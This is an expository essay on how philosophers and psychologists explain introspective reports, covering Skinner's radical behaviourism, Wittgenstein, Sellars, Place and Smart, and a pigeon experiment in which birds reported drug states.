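# Naturalistic explanations of introspective reports, and the limits of peripheralist behaviourism

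## What introspective reports are and what has to be explained

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection roughly as a way for people to learn about their own current or very recent mental states, which nobody else can learn about in the same way, though no simple definition is widely accepted. People report what they learn this way every day. They tell a dentist that a tooth aches, or a friend that they feel anxious, and the listener understands them without being able to inspect the ache or the anxiety.

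An introspective report is a statement that a speaker makes about their own current or very recent inner state without relying on the kind of evidence others would use. If a man sees himself scowling in a mirror and concludes that he is angry, he has learned something about his own mind, but his statement "I am angry" is not an introspective report.

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how to explain such reports. One dispute is whether ordinary learning, together with other psychological mechanisms, can account for them in full, even if nobody has settled what an ache or a thought is. Another is whether the explanation needs anything besides events at the sense organs, muscles and glands. Arthur Falk, a philosopher at Western Michigan University, took up both questions in *Learning to Report One's Introspections* (1975).

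### The four steps of a report

A woman who has stared at a blue lamp turns to a white wall and says, "I see an orange after-image." A patient says, "My tooth has a dull ache." A man on a train, when his companion asks what is on his mind, says, "I was counting the stops." Each of them goes through four steps:

1. A state occurs in the speaker.
2. The speaker discriminates the state, which means that he or she responds to it in one way and to its absence, or to some other state, in another.
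3. The speaker selects a learned word: "orange" and not "green", "dull" and not "sharp".
4. The speaker utters it.

Some of these steps can occur without the others. A teething baby responds to its sore gum by crying but has no word for it, while a polite guest has the word but doesn't say it. A malingerer says "my back hurts" when he has no ache. Moore (2001), in *On Psychological Terms That Appeal to the Mental*, mentions people with serious injuries in battle or athletic competition who report no pain until later, if at all. Their silence alone does not show whether they had no pain or had pain they didn't notice.

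This scheme assumes that the state exists before the speaker detects it, and not all philosophers accept this for every case. Suppose someone says inwardly, "I am now saying to myself the words...", and finishes the sentence with any nonsense. The statement is true, and the speaker knows it, but only because saying it made it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to illustrate a dispute over the conditions a process must meet to count as introspection. Few philosophers contest that introspection yields judgments about the thinker's own current, or nearly current, mental states. Many add that the knowledge must come directly, that the thinker must detect a state that already existed, or that introspection takes special effort. The definition of an introspective report given above includes the uncontested conditions and a weak form of directness. It leaves out detection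 and effort, since requiring detection would settle one of the disputed questions by definition.

Statements about oneself also differ in what they are about. The philosopher Uljana Feest, following Robbins, distinguishes reports of experiences such as pain, reports of other mental states such as intentions and preferences, and statements about one's own personality. Statements about personality fall outside the definition because personality traits are not current states. Reports of intentions meet the definition, but the mechanism that produces them may well differ from the one that produces reports of pain.

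### Explaining a report without settling what it is about

A naturalistic explanation of introspective reports uses only natural causes, such as learning, perception and brain processes. It is ontologically neutral if it explains why a person makes a report without assuming that the reported thing exists or that it is a particular kind of thing.

The after-image shows why neutrality is attractive. Nothing on the wall is orange, and presumably nothing inside the woman's skull is either, so it is unclear what she is reporting. Early twentieth-century philosophers who believed in sense-data, private objects of immediate awareness, could answer that she was acquainted with an orange sense-datum. H. H. Price wrote in 1932 that when he looked at a tomato, he could not doubt that something red and round was present, whatever he might doubt about the tomato. Critics of sense-data held that people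 experience ordinary objects, and they too relied on introspection. As Spener recounts in *Introspecting in the Twentieth Century*, philosophers in this debate found their own descriptions of experience obvious, and then had to explain how their opponents could introspect and get it so wrong. Materialists such as U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart later answered instead that sensations are processes in the brain.

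This dispute is unlikely to end soon, but a psychologist can ask why the woman says "orange" without waiting for it to be settled. Whichever philosopher is right, the psychologist can study the lamp, the condition of the woman's eyes and brain, and the lessons in which she learned her colour words. An explanation of this kind is neutral, in that it allows for sense-data but does not require them. It must still name causes. Something has to occur in the woman for her to respond to, even if the explanation leaves open what kind of thing it is.

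### Three kinds of behaviourism

Introspective reports gave behaviourists particular trouble. John B. Watson launched behaviourism in 1913 by proposing that psychologists study behaviour and stop treating consciousness as an object of observation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives the usual account, in which the introspective method of his day had broken down because trained observers in different laboratories could not agree on, for example, whether thoughts without images exist. Costall (2006), in *‘Introspectionism’ and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, calls this story largely a myth and argues that introspection never dominated modern psychology and never left it. Either way, Watson expected his view to bring about "the elimination of self-observation" and of the reports that came from it. But a report such as "my tooth aches" is speech, and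 speech is behaviour, so a science of behaviour has to explain it.

Behaviourists took three quite different positions here, and critics have often run them together.

Methodological behaviourism holds that psychologists should not study mental states, because mental states are private and science may study only what is public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism treats this as a dominant theme in Watson's writings. A person can follow this rule and still believe in aches, but the rule does not explain how people come to talk about them.

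Logical behaviourism is a thesis about what psychological terms mean. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel held in the 1930s that such a term must refer to something others can check, such as behaviour, a bodily state that accompanies it, or a disposition to behave. On the dispositional version, "I am in pain" means something like "I am disposed to groan and flinch." Gilbert Ryle reached a similar position in 1949 by studying ordinary usage. Moore illustrates a difficulty for this view with a man who has a toothache, asking whether people who pity him do so because he puts his hand to his cheek. Moore is not sure that anyone ever held so extreme a view. Ryle, for example, acknowledged "twinges" and "tickles" that people know they have but observers apparently cannot detect in their behaviour, though he never worked out how people know of them.

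Radical behaviourism is B. F. Skinner's position. In *The operational analysis of psychological terms*, Skinner (1945) complained that behaviourism had "never finished an adequate formulation of verbal reports" and so could not convincingly incorporate subjective terms. He proposed to admit private events, which are physical events inside the body that their owner can respond to but others cannot directly observe. "My toothache is just as physical as my typewriter, though not public," he wrote (reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*). Decades later, he said that this was where he disagreed with Watson. He held that the objective and the subjective differ in how private events come to control speech, not in the nature of the data (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*).

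Accounts differ on how much of a role Skinner gave private events. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as extending the behaviourist ban from inner experience to inner physiology, while Moore, who defends him, emphasises that private events can influence behaviour. The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Skinner denied that a private event starts behaviour on its own, and he looked for the real causes in a person's history and surroundings. But he allowed that a private event can have discriminative control, which means that a response has come, through learning, to occur when a certain condition is present and not when it is absent. A red traffic light controls braking in this way. This kind of control matters for reports because a toothache that has it can occasion the word "toothache". According to Natsoulas (1970), in *Concerning introspective "knowledge"*,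 Skinner even took introspective awareness itself to be a verbal response. On that view, the woman does not first become aware of the after-image and then find words for it.

### The two ends of the periphery

A behaviourist who admits private events still has to say where in the body they happen. Peripheralist behaviourism, or peripheralism, is the view that events at the body's periphery, or overt behaviour, control introspective reports, and that events arising in the brain do not. The periphery consists of the sense organs, which receive input, and the muscles and glands, which produce responses. Besides the eyes and ears, Floyd Allport's *Social Psychology* (1924) counts as sense organs the interoceptors, whose sensations form the basis of feeling and emotion, and the proprioceptors, which lie in the muscles, tendons and joints and respond to movement.

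Peripheralists need an introspective report to start at a sense organ as well as end in behaviour. An after-image begins largely with changes in the retina, and a toothache with receptors in the tooth, but silent counting has no such obvious starting point. The natural place to look is the speech muscles. If the man on the train was speaking very slightly as he counted, proprioceptors in his tongue and throat could register the movement, and he could report his thought much as he might report that his arm had moved. Watson speculated along these lines when he placed thought in the vocal tract.

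The opposing view allows for central events, which are brain events that can occur without a matching event at the sense organs or muscles. Some behaviourists accepted inner processes of this general kind. Edward Tolman wrote in 1948 of a "central control room" where the brain turns incoming impulses into a map of the surroundings, and Clark Hull placed variables such as drive and habit strength between stimulus and response.

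In 1969 Skinner wrote that, as far as anyone knew, people carry out covert responses with the same organs as observable ones, on a smaller scale. By 1988 he was willing to count the action of efferent nerves, which carry signals out towards the muscles, as behaviour even when no muscle responds. Moore quotes both statements, and the change matters for his own account, which holds that people detect their covert responses through interoceptors and proprioceptors. If a response never reaches a muscle, the proprioceptors there have no movement to register, and a person who reports the response must detect it in some other way. Thomas Natsoulas raised a related objection in the 1980s. He pointed out that, on the behaviourist account, nobody can be aware of anything that does not stimulate a sense receptor, and he asked why brain processes cannot be objects of introspection. Moore concedes that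 motor and sensory functions overlap in the cortex and may meet at "relatively central" points, but he leaves the matter unresolved.

Experiments can bear on this dispute. If peripheralism is right, removing the peripheral event behind a report should make the report fail or change, and stimulating the brain alone should not produce the report.

### Falk's proposal

Falk's paper appeared in the September 1975 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. According to its abstract, Falk argues for "a purely naturalistic underpinning" of the practice of reporting one's introspections, without taking a position on the ontological status of what people report. He also presents evidence that peripheralist behaviourism cannot supply that underpinning. The abstract lists a definition of introspection, a criticism of rival definitions and a classification of introspections into six types. For some of these types,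 Falk offers evidence that the reports rest on stimulus generalisation and possibly also on conditioning to covert mediating responses.

Stimulus generalisation is the tendency of a response learned to one stimulus to occur, more weakly, to similar ones. A dog that has learned to salivate at one tone will also salivate, though less, at a similar tone. On this account of the after-image, the woman learned the word "orange" from fruit and crayons, and it comes to her again because the blue lamp has left her in a state like the one those objects produce.

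A mediating response is an unobserved response that psychologists assume occurs between a stimulus and the overt behaviour and itself acts as a stimulus. If two quite dissimilar things evoke the same covert response in a child, a word the child learns in the presence of one may also occur in the presence of the other, because the covert response is there both times. Falk's "possibly" applies only to this mechanism.

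Both mechanisms come from behaviourist learning theory. Falk, unusually, keeps the behaviourists' account of learning but rejects the restriction to the periphery. This combination is coherent because generalisation requires two stimuli to have similar effects, but does not require both to act on a sense organ. An experiment in his reference list, by Doty and Rutledge (1959), concerned generalisation between cortical and peripheral stimulation, which is the kind of evidence the position needs. Mediating responses are harder to reconcile with his position. Psychologists often pictured them as faint muscular or glandular reactions, which would suit a peripheralist. They count against peripheralism only if they can occur in the brain alone.

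### What a successful explanation must cover

An explanation of introspective reports has to account for how people learn the words. In 1945, Skinner asked how anyone can reinforce the response "toothache" correctly without contact with the tooth. He answered that teachers rely on public events that accompany the private one. This limits how precise the teaching can be. Early in the twentieth century, the structuralists, psychologists who tried to break experience down into its elements, claimed that a trained person might introspect as many as 42,415 different sensations. Moore objects that no community of speakers could establish such a fine-grained vocabulary for stimuli it cannot access precisely.

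The public events that a child needed while learning a word may be absent when the adult uses it, so what triggers a report on a given occasion needs a separate explanation. Skinner saw that this creates a problem for a science that aims to predict. An investigator can observe a public stimulus and predict the response, but usually has to infer a private stimulus from the response. If the only evidence for an ache is the word "ache", citing the ache as the cause of the word explains very little, so the investigator needs independent evidence of the private event.

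The explanation must also show why speakers usually need no outward evidence. The woman does not check her face before she mentions the after-image. If people knew their own minds only by watching their own behaviour, as they watch other people's, she would have nothing to go on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no prominent thinker defends that view in its extreme form, and the psychologist Daryl Bem comes closest. Alison Gopnik argues that children apply the same theory of mind to themselves as to others, and she has good evidence that they become able to report their own past false beliefs no earlier than they can report someone else's. But even she allows that people can draw some conclusions about their own states when they are "perfectly still and silent".

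Finally, speakers sometimes err. Some philosophers have asked whether a sincere introspective report can be mistaken at all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong took the claim that such reports are incorrigible to mean that error is logically impossible. Incorrigibility in this sense is hard to reconcile with a naturalistic basis for the reports, because discrimination and the selection of a word are causal processes that can go wrong.

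The best-known evidence of error comes from Richard Nisbett, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues. They asked people in a shopping centre why they had chosen a particular pair of stockings. The position of the stockings had influenced their choices, but the shoppers seemed unaware of this and denied it when the experimenters suggested it. In another study, participants who rated job applicants did not realise how strongly a story about spilt coffee had affected their judgment of an applicant's flexibility. The participants' explanations closely matched the guesses of outside observers, which suggests that both groups drew on the same common-sense theories. These errors concern causes, however, and a shopper who is wrong about why she preferred a pair of stockings can still be right that she preferred it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people can know their current sensations with "near certainty".

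Errors about the states themselves are much harder to catch, because nobody else can observe those states. McKilliam, in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, notes that many researchers think these obstacles are difficult or even impossible to overcome, and that some would abandon introspective reports as evidence for that reason. A causal account of the reports would give investigators another way to look for mistakes. If they knew which conditions disturb discrimination or the choice of a word, they could suspect a report made under those conditions without inspecting the state.

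## How speakers learn words for states their teachers cannot observe

A parent can correct a child who calls a ripe tomato "green", because both of them can see the tomato. After enough correction and approval, the child learns to say "red" in response to the colour. "Toothache" is harder to teach, because the parent cannot check the word against the child's pain.

Skinner thought that public events allow people to teach these words in four ways. He listed them in 1945 and discussed them at greater length in *Verbal Behavior* (1957).

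### Skinner's four routes

The simplest way to teach such a word relies on a public event that accompanies the private one. A parent sees a child take a hard blow on the shin and teaches the child to say "that hurts". The parent relies on the blow or the broken skin, but the child also feels the pain, and later the pain alone can prompt the words. Skinner compared this with a blind man learning the names of objects on a tray from a sighted teacher. The teacher approves or corrects each name by looking at the object, while the man relies on touch. He learns the names because the look of an object and its feel go together. Blows and pains go together less reliably, but Skinner thought this was good enough. In his 1945 paper, in a passage reprinted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he noted that a word can be learned even if the teacher approves it only occasionally and sometimes wrongly.

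Often the parent sees no blow. A child with a bad tooth holds a hand to the jaw, grimaces and groans, and the parent infers the toothache from these collateral responses, which nobody had to teach. Skinner considered this the more common method. Speakers can also use it to learn more words. If they already have words for several features of a condition, they can describe it, and listeners can then supply a name for the whole. He thought people acquire most of their private vocabulary in this way, "from heartburn to Weltschmerz". However, this cannot explain how speakers learn their first such words, because it requires them to have some already.

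On the third route, the teacher never deals with the private event. A child learns "stab" from knives and forks and later complains of a stabbing pain, because the pain has something in common with the public case. Skinner's examples include "agitated", "depressed" and "ebullient". He warned against taking such words too literally. A patient with a sharp pain in his side need not have anything pointed there, as long as the pain resembles what people feel when needles and knives prick or cut them. "Ebullient" has no such history, so Skinner thought one must look for something inside the speaker that actually resembles bubbling up.

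The fourth route applies to a speaker's own behaviour. The man silently counting stops on the train presumably learned to say "I'm counting" as a boy, when he counted aloud and his parents could hear him. People tend to do things in the easiest way that still works, and they learn that others punish or complain about some of what they do aloud, so the counting shrinks until nobody else can detect it. According to Skinner, it still stimulates the man much as counting aloud did, only more faintly, so he can report it in the words he already has. Skinner used silent reading to show how faint this stimulation can be. He followed Ryle in dating the discovery of silent reading to the Middle Ages, but added in a footnote that the late discovery was probably that it could be almost as effective as reading aloud.

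In 1945 Skinner presented these four possibilities as exhaustive, but in *Verbal Behavior* he wrote only that there are "at least four". The later wording is safer, since he gave no argument ruling out a fifth.

### Why the words stay imprecise

A teacher can help a child distinguish scarlet from crimson by putting two ribbons side by side and approving "scarlet" for only one of them, but nobody can do this with two aches. The public signs of pain can also mislead the teacher, since a child may take a hard blow and feel little, or groan for some other reason. A metaphor may attach to a property of the private event that no teacher had in mind. In the fourth route, speakers learn words for their overt behaviour and keep using them when that behaviour becomes covert. Skinner expected this route to give the most accurate words, provided that the behaviour changes only in size, but it covers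 only the speaker's own behaviour.

His fullest example is "I am hungry". A parent may accept this from a child because lunch was hours ago, because the child runs to the table when the dinner bell rings, or because the child says he could eat a horse. The child also has hunger pangs at the time. All of these come to influence the child's use of the sentence, and neither speaker nor listener can tell how much each contributes on a given occasion. Someone who finishes a meal and says "I was hungrier than I thought" is judging by the amount eaten, which anyone at the table could see.

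Skinner concluded that words for private events have "never formed a stable and acceptable vocabulary" (reprinted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation). He also argued that people may never make a distinction if their community cannot force them to, and so they know their inner states less precisely than they know the objects around them. Many philosophers have held instead that each person knows his or her own mind best.

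The inference from poor vocabulary to poor self-knowledge is weaker than the rest of the argument. Skinner pointed out that someone throwing a ball times the movement by the stimulation from his own arm, and that no community has to teach him to do so. Similarly, a person who has one word for two kinds of toothache may still chew on the left with one and avoid cold drinks with the other. Skinner's four routes limit what people can say about such differences, but this does not show that people fail to respond to them.

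### Wittgenstein and the natural expression of pain

Ludwig Wittgenstein started from a similar point in his *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. He observed that nobody could teach a child the word "toothache" if human beings showed no outward signs of pain. He then argued for the stronger claim that a person could not give such a word a meaning on their own, by attending to the sensation and naming it.

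Wittgenstein imagined a man who keeps a diary about a recurring sensation that he cannot define in ordinary words and that has no outward expression. The man concentrates on the sensation, decides to call it "S", and writes "S" on every day that it occurs. For this decision to give "S" a meaning, there must be a difference between using the sign correctly and merely believing that one has. But when the man writes "S" on Thursday, he can rely only on his impression that this is the same sensation as on Monday, and that impression is what needs checking. Wittgenstein compared consulting one's memory in such a case to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. He concluded that if whatever seems right to the diarist is right, then one cannot speak of "right" here.

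A. J. Ayer replied in 1954 that every check has to stop somewhere. A traveller who looks up a train in the timetable must trust his own eyes, so if recognition without further support is worthless, it undermines public language too. Defenders of Wittgenstein answer that the traveller can at least be shown to be wrong, for example when no train arrives, whereas nothing could ever conflict with the diarist's entries. The dispute is still open, but explaining actual reports does not require settling it, because Wittgenstein's target was a language that no second person could possibly learn, and people learn to talk about toothaches from others.

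Wittgenstein also allowed that "S" could acquire a use. Suppose the diarist finds that whenever he writes it, an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can then announce the rise without looking at the instrument, and other people can check whether he is right.

Wittgenstein and Skinner describe much the same lesson in ordinary pain words. A child hurts himself and cries, and adults talk to him and teach him exclamations and, later, sentences. For Skinner, the pain is a stimulus and the child learns to respond to it with the right word. Wittgenstein instead proposed, as one possibility, that "it hurts" replaces the crying and does not describe it. The child would then not have to identify the pain before speaking, any more than before crying. This would explain why it sounds odd to ask someone how he knows he is in pain.

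The suggestion fits pain better than it fits most other states. People have no natural cry for an orange after-image, so the woman who reports one cannot have learned her words as a substitute for it. Even "pain" has uses unlike a cry. A patient can say "I was in pain yesterday" or "if the pain comes back, I'll phone you" while feeling well. Replacing crying with words can therefore be only the beginning of what a child learns.

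### Sellars's story of Jones

Words for thoughts are harder still to teach, because thoughts often have no natural expression and nothing happens to the thinker that a parent could see. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told a story, which he called a myth, about how such words could have come into use. He did not claim that they did so in this way.

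The story begins with people who can talk about public objects, behaviour and the meaning of one another's spoken words, but have no words for thoughts. A man named Jones notices that his neighbours act intelligently even when they say nothing. To explain this, he proposes a theory in which overt speech is the last stage of a process that begins with inner episodes, which he calls thoughts. He models them on speech, so a thought can be about rain just as a sentence can, though it involves no sound or movement of the tongue. At this stage "thought" is a theoretical word, as "molecule" was for chemists who had never observed one.

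Jones teaches the theory to the others, and they apply it to each other on the basis of behaviour. When Dick takes an umbrella and glances at the sky, Tom says, "Dick is thinking that it will rain." Dick can apply the theory to himself from the same evidence. Jones then trains him by approving when he says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour supports this, and disapproving when his behaviour counts against it. In time Dick can use these words, which began as part of a theory, to report what he is thinking without observing his own behaviour, and he is usually right.

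Skinner could accept every step of this training, which resembles his own second route. Sellars adds an account of how the words have a meaning before anyone uses them to report. Their meaning comes from the theory, so the teacher does not have to create it by pairing a word with a hidden event. This helps with thoughts about absent or imaginary things, for which no pairing seems available. Sellars also did not have to treat silent thinking as very small-scale speech, as Skinner did on his fourth route. Jones uses speech only as a model for thoughts, so they could turn out to be brain events that never reach the muscles.

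The story depends on the factual assumption that something in Dick varies with what he is thinking and can, through training, come to control his words. Otherwise, even after years of Jones's approval and disapproval, Dick would still have to watch his own behaviour to tell what he was thinking.

### Pigeons that reported drug states

Experiments can test whether training can give an inner state this kind of control, but psychologists were slow to run them. Schlinger (2013) observed in *A Functional Analysis of Psychological Terms Redux* that Skinner's approach to language had still not been fully carried through almost seventy years after he introduced it. Lubinski and Thompson (1987), however, had already reported an experiment in *An Animal Model of the Interpersonal Communication of Interoceptive (Private) States* in which one pigeon informed another which kind of drug it had received.

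The experiment used five birds. Three learned to report and two learned to ask, in adjoining chambers separated by a transparent partition. The reporting birds spent about six weeks learning that while a blue light flashed, pecks on one key would bring grain and pecks on another would bring water. After that, each session began with an injection into the muscle of cocaine (3 mg per kg of body weight), the sedative pentobarbital (8 mg per kg) or only saline, all in the same volume. The bird waited in the dark for 20 minutes while the drug took effect. Then three keys lit up, showing letters that stood for "stimulant", "depressant" and "no drug".

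Five pecks on the key that matched the injection turned on the blue light, and the bird could then collect its food or water. Five pecks on a wrong key turned the lights off for four seconds. The birds were hungry on some days and thirsty on others, so that their choices would not depend on one need or reward.

The birds took about seven months to learn this, or about ten according to a later article by Lubinski and Thompson. In the last 40 training sessions, their overall accuracy was 90 per cent, and each bird scored at least 80 per cent under every combination of injection and deprivation. These figures include only the first choice of each session, because once a bird had received a reward, it could have got the rest right by repeating whatever had just worked.

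The asking birds had an easier task. They learned to peck a key labelled "How do you feel?", then a key labelled "Thank you", and then to match the letter for a class of drug with the letter for the particular drug, such as "stimulant" with "cocaine". The English labels were for human readers and meant nothing to the pigeons.

Lubinski and Thompson then put the birds together in pairs and made each bird's next step depend on the other's:

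1. The asking bird pecked "How do you feel?", which lit the three keys in its partner's chamber.
2. The reporting bird pecked the key that matched its injection.
3. The asking bird pecked "Thank you", which started the blue light for its partner and displayed the letter that the partner had chosen.
4. The asking bird used that letter to pick the particular drug and received grain if it was right.

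The three reporting birds received different injections on any given day, so an asking bird could not reuse one partner's answer with the next. Over 40 days, each reporting bird made the correct first choice at least 90 per cent of the time under each injection, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance. Both birds in a pair were correct on 70 to 100 per cent of first exchanges, depending on the reporting bird and the drug, compared with about 11 per cent expected by chance.

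The next test used two drugs the birds had never received. Amphetamine is a stimulant with effects like those of cocaine, and chlordiazepoxide, sold as Librium, is a tranquilliser with effects like those of pentobarbital. If the birds had learned to respond to how a drug affected them, they should peck "stimulant" after amphetamine and "depressant" after chlordiazepoxide. They did so on 92 per cent of first choices after amphetamine and 100 per cent after chlordiazepoxide.

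Finally, the researchers gave the birds free access to food and water for 24 hours before some sessions and disconnected the food and water keys. A correct choice now produced only the flashing light. The birds made the correct first choice in 17 of these 18 sessions.

| Injection | Correct first choices when hungry or thirsty | Correct first choices after free food and water |
|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine | 11 of 12 | 5 of 6 |
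| Chlordiazepoxide | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Saline | 21 of 24 | 6 of 6 |

The transfer to new drugs is the most informative result, although the percentages slightly overstate the evidence. The birds were still rewarded for choosing the expected key in these sessions, so only a bird's first injection of each new drug, such as amphetamine, was a pure test. All three birds chose the expected key the first time they received each new drug, giving six correct choices out of six. If they had noticed only that they were drugged and had guessed between the two drug keys, the chance of this result would have been about 1 in 64.

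The sessions without hunger or thirst are harder to interpret. The blue light had accompanied food and water for many months and could easily have remained rewarding for a few exchanges. The birds kept reporting without being fed for it, but this does not show that they had any interest in informing their partners.

### What the critics denied

In *Species and individual differences in communication based on private states*, Lubinski and Thompson (1993) presented the experiment as a model of how people learn to report feelings. The journal published commentaries with the article, and several commentators doubted that the experiment modelled human reports closely enough.

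Donald Baer, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, thought it plausible but unproven that the birds' inner states controlled their choices. The experimenters knew only what they had injected at least 20 minutes earlier. Perhaps the three kinds of injection differed in some other way that the birds could notice at the time.

Two details count against this. The birds' responses transferred to new drugs, as expected if they were responding to the drugs' effects. If they were responding to a cue from the injection itself, cocaine and amphetamine would have had to share that cue by coincidence. Also, before the paired sessions began, one bird appeared to develop a tolerance to pentobarbital. It started pecking both the "no drug" and the "depressant" keys, although the injection had not changed. After the researchers raised the dose to 12 milligrams per kilogram, its accuracy stayed high.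 The bird's report apparently varied with the drug's effect on it, though this evidence comes from a single pigeon.

The experiment does not show which effect of the drugs the birds responded to. Their own pecking speed is an unlikely cue, since they took almost the same average time to earn 40 rewards on cocaine (382 seconds) as on pentobarbital (391 seconds). But they could have responded to the drugs' direct effects on the brain or to changes in the heart, gut and muscles. Lubinski and Thompson suggested that some nerve cells in the brain respond to chemicals in the blood much as taste cells respond to chemicals on the tongue. If so, an animal could report a state without any signal from the periphery, but they did not test this with the pigeons.

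Baer and Marc Branch, of the University of Florida, both objected that the training was too reliable to model how people learn such words. Skinner had set out to explain how a teacher who cannot observe a state can teach a word for it. In the experiment, the teacher chose the drug and so knew which one the bird had received, and every correct report earned a reward. Lubinski and Thompson had acknowledged this difference in 1987. They showed how a reliable teacher can bring a report under the control of an inner state, but left it uncertain whether an ordinary parent can. Branch asked whether they could modify the procedure to bring it closer to the human case. One way would be to reward the birds according to an outward sign that only partly matched the drug.

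He also raised a difficulty for Skinner's account itself. When two cues are both present whenever an animal receives a reward, the more reliable cue often comes to control the animal's behaviour and the other may gain no control, an effect called overshadowing. A parent who teaches "that hurts" goes by the blow and the tears, so these predict the parent's approval better than the pain does. Skinner's account therefore has to explain why the child does not learn to say "that hurts" about blows and tears. Skinner had touched on this in 1945, when he wrote that the private event in a toothache is dominant because of its intensity, not because of how the community reinforces the word (B. F. Skinner Foundation). That may be true of toothache, but it does not help with mild states such as faint unease. Another reply is that the child and the parent receive different cues. The child cannot see its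 own grimace, and a blow, a fall and an earache may have little in common from the child's side except that they hurt.

Michael Bamberg, a psychologist at Clark University, rejected any comparison with human emotion. He argued that having an emotion involves interpreting bodily stimulation within a social setting, and that talking about the emotion is part of the emotion itself. He pointed out that children report being happy and sad at the same time about the same event, and that the pigeons never had to make sense of what they felt. This is a fair objection to treating the birds as a model of all emotional talk, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that learning can attach an arbitrary sign to an internal condition. Bamberg did not dispute that claim as an account of animals.

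Critics of earlier pigeon experiments had argued that the birds were merely responding to the equipment, not communicating. Lubinski and Thompson answered by citing a 1984 study by Lubinski and Kenneth MacCorquodale, in which one pigeon reported the colour of a hidden light to another. Once the reporting bird had had enough to eat and drink, it stopped reporting when an opaque screen hid its partner and started again after the researchers removed the screen. The partner's presence mattered, but largely because it pecked at the partition and made aggressive displays until it got a response. Lubinski and Thompson conceded that they had no reason to think the birds reported mainly to affect the other bird, and they did not claim that the exchange was language.

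William Baum questioned the notion of a private event. If such events are private in principle, he argued, they differ in kind from public events, and behaviourists are back with the division between mind and matter that they wanted to avoid. If they are private only in practice, their privacy is unimportant. The experiment supports the second option, at least for drug states, because the person who gave the injection knew what caused the state, even though one pigeon had to learn about it from the other. In *No need for private events in a science of behavior* (2011), Baum later argued that behavioural science can do without private events entirely.

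### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky raised a different objection to Skinner's explanations in his 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*. Skinner held that when a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky replied that the same person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low. Skinner would have to name a different property as the stimulus for each remark, and he could do so only after hearing it. A stimulus identified this way only redescribes the response, without predicting or explaining it.

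Everyone could examine the painting in Chomsky's example. But an investigator studying a private event often has only the speaker's words, as Skinner had conceded in 1945. In 1957 Skinner wrote that if investigators could produce the events behind "I am depressed" at will, they could predict and control that response as well as they do responses to external stimuli.

Drug injections come close to this. Lubinski and Thompson chose the drug and the dose, and they knew which key should follow before the bird touched one. Their predictions could have been wrong, and occasionally were. Baer was right that the researchers did not observe the state itself, but they did not infer it from the bird's report that day. Pharmacologists can establish which receptors a drug acts on by studying isolated tissue. The prediction for the new drugs was somewhat less independent, because it was based partly on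 how other animals had classified them in earlier experiments, but it was not based on the choices it was meant to predict.

Experimenters can specify a private stimulus without waiting for the response, so the reply to Chomsky succeeds on that point, but it fails as a defence of Skinner's account of ordinary conversation. The pigeons had only one question to answer and three keys to choose from, so they did not face the difficulty that the painting was meant to illustrate. The experiment does not explain why a visitor to a gallery comments on the painter's nationality and not on the wallpaper. Skinner also lacked independent grounds for some of the private events he proposed. He considered people who learn "beautiful" from pictures and then say it for the first time about a piece of music. He argued that if the picture and the music share no physical property that could explain this, both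 must produce a common private event. He acknowledged that this appears to beg the question, since the only sign of the private event is that people use the word.

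## How words for outer things come to describe inner states

Most words in introspective reports, such as "orange" and "stabbing", also describe public things. Skinner explained this borrowing, his third route, by something the public and private cases share, but he could not always say what it was. In the 1950s U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart, philosophers who had been colleagues in Adelaide, proposed an account of what speakers tell others when they use these words. Falk cites both and thanks Smart for comments on the paper.

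### Place and the phenomenological fallacy

When the woman reports her after-image, there is nothing orange on the wall or in her skull, so the orange thing can seem to exist in her mind, outside the physical world.

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place argued that a person who reports an after-image is not reporting a coloured thing. He called it the "phenomenological fallacy" to assume that people who describe how things look, sound or feel to them are describing the literal properties of objects on "a peculiar sort of internal cinema or television screen". Place thought the physiologist Charles Sherrington had made this mistake. Sherrington could trace the physical causes from sunlight entering the eye to electrical disturbances in the brain. But the person then sees a bright disc in the sky, and nothing about the disc would lead anyone to think of a brain. Sherrington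 concluded that there must be two series of events, one physical and one mental.

Place thought the fallacy came from getting the order of learning wrong. He argued that children learn to describe things before they learn to describe how things look, whereas people suppose that children start with the looks and work out from them how things are. Children recognise a leaf by its look, but they can call the leaf green long before they can talk about its look. They later describe an experience by mentioning the things that normally cause it. A man who reports a green after-image is saying that he is having the sort of experience he normally has when he looks at a green patch of light.

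This does not mean he is talking about his brain. People can describe their aches without knowing that they have brains, and "he is in pain but nothing is going on in his brain" is not a contradiction. Place claimed only that the experience might turn out to be a brain process, as lightning turned out to be a motion of electric charges.

More than thirty years later, Place (1989), in *Low Claim Assertions*, traced the idea to an unpublished paper by his Adelaide colleague C. B. Martin. Martin had noticed that speakers use phrases such as "it looks like" and "as if" to withdraw a claim. Someone who says "there is a red patch on the wall" can be wrong about the wall, but if he says "it's as if there were a red patch on the wall", he makes no claim about the wall that could be wrong. Place called this the "linguistic by-product" theory of introspection because, on this view, speakers learn to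 describe their experiences in the course of learning to describe their surroundings.

### Smart's topic-neutral description

Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, proposed that a person who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is saying, roughly, that something is going on like what goes on when he is awake with his eyes open and there is an orange in good light in front of him.

Smart called expressions such as "something is going on which is like" topic-neutral because they leave open what kind of thing is going on. A materialist, a believer in immaterial souls and a peasant who has never heard of neurons can therefore all make the same report. Smart compared the report with "someone is in the room". If the doctor is in the room, a person who has never heard of doctors can say this truly, and the "someone" is the doctor, not a second person.

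Smart's formula is too demanding if taken literally, because a child who has seen the colour only in crayons can report an orange after-image without knowing what an orange is. But Smart said only that the report means "something like this", so a different example would work equally well.

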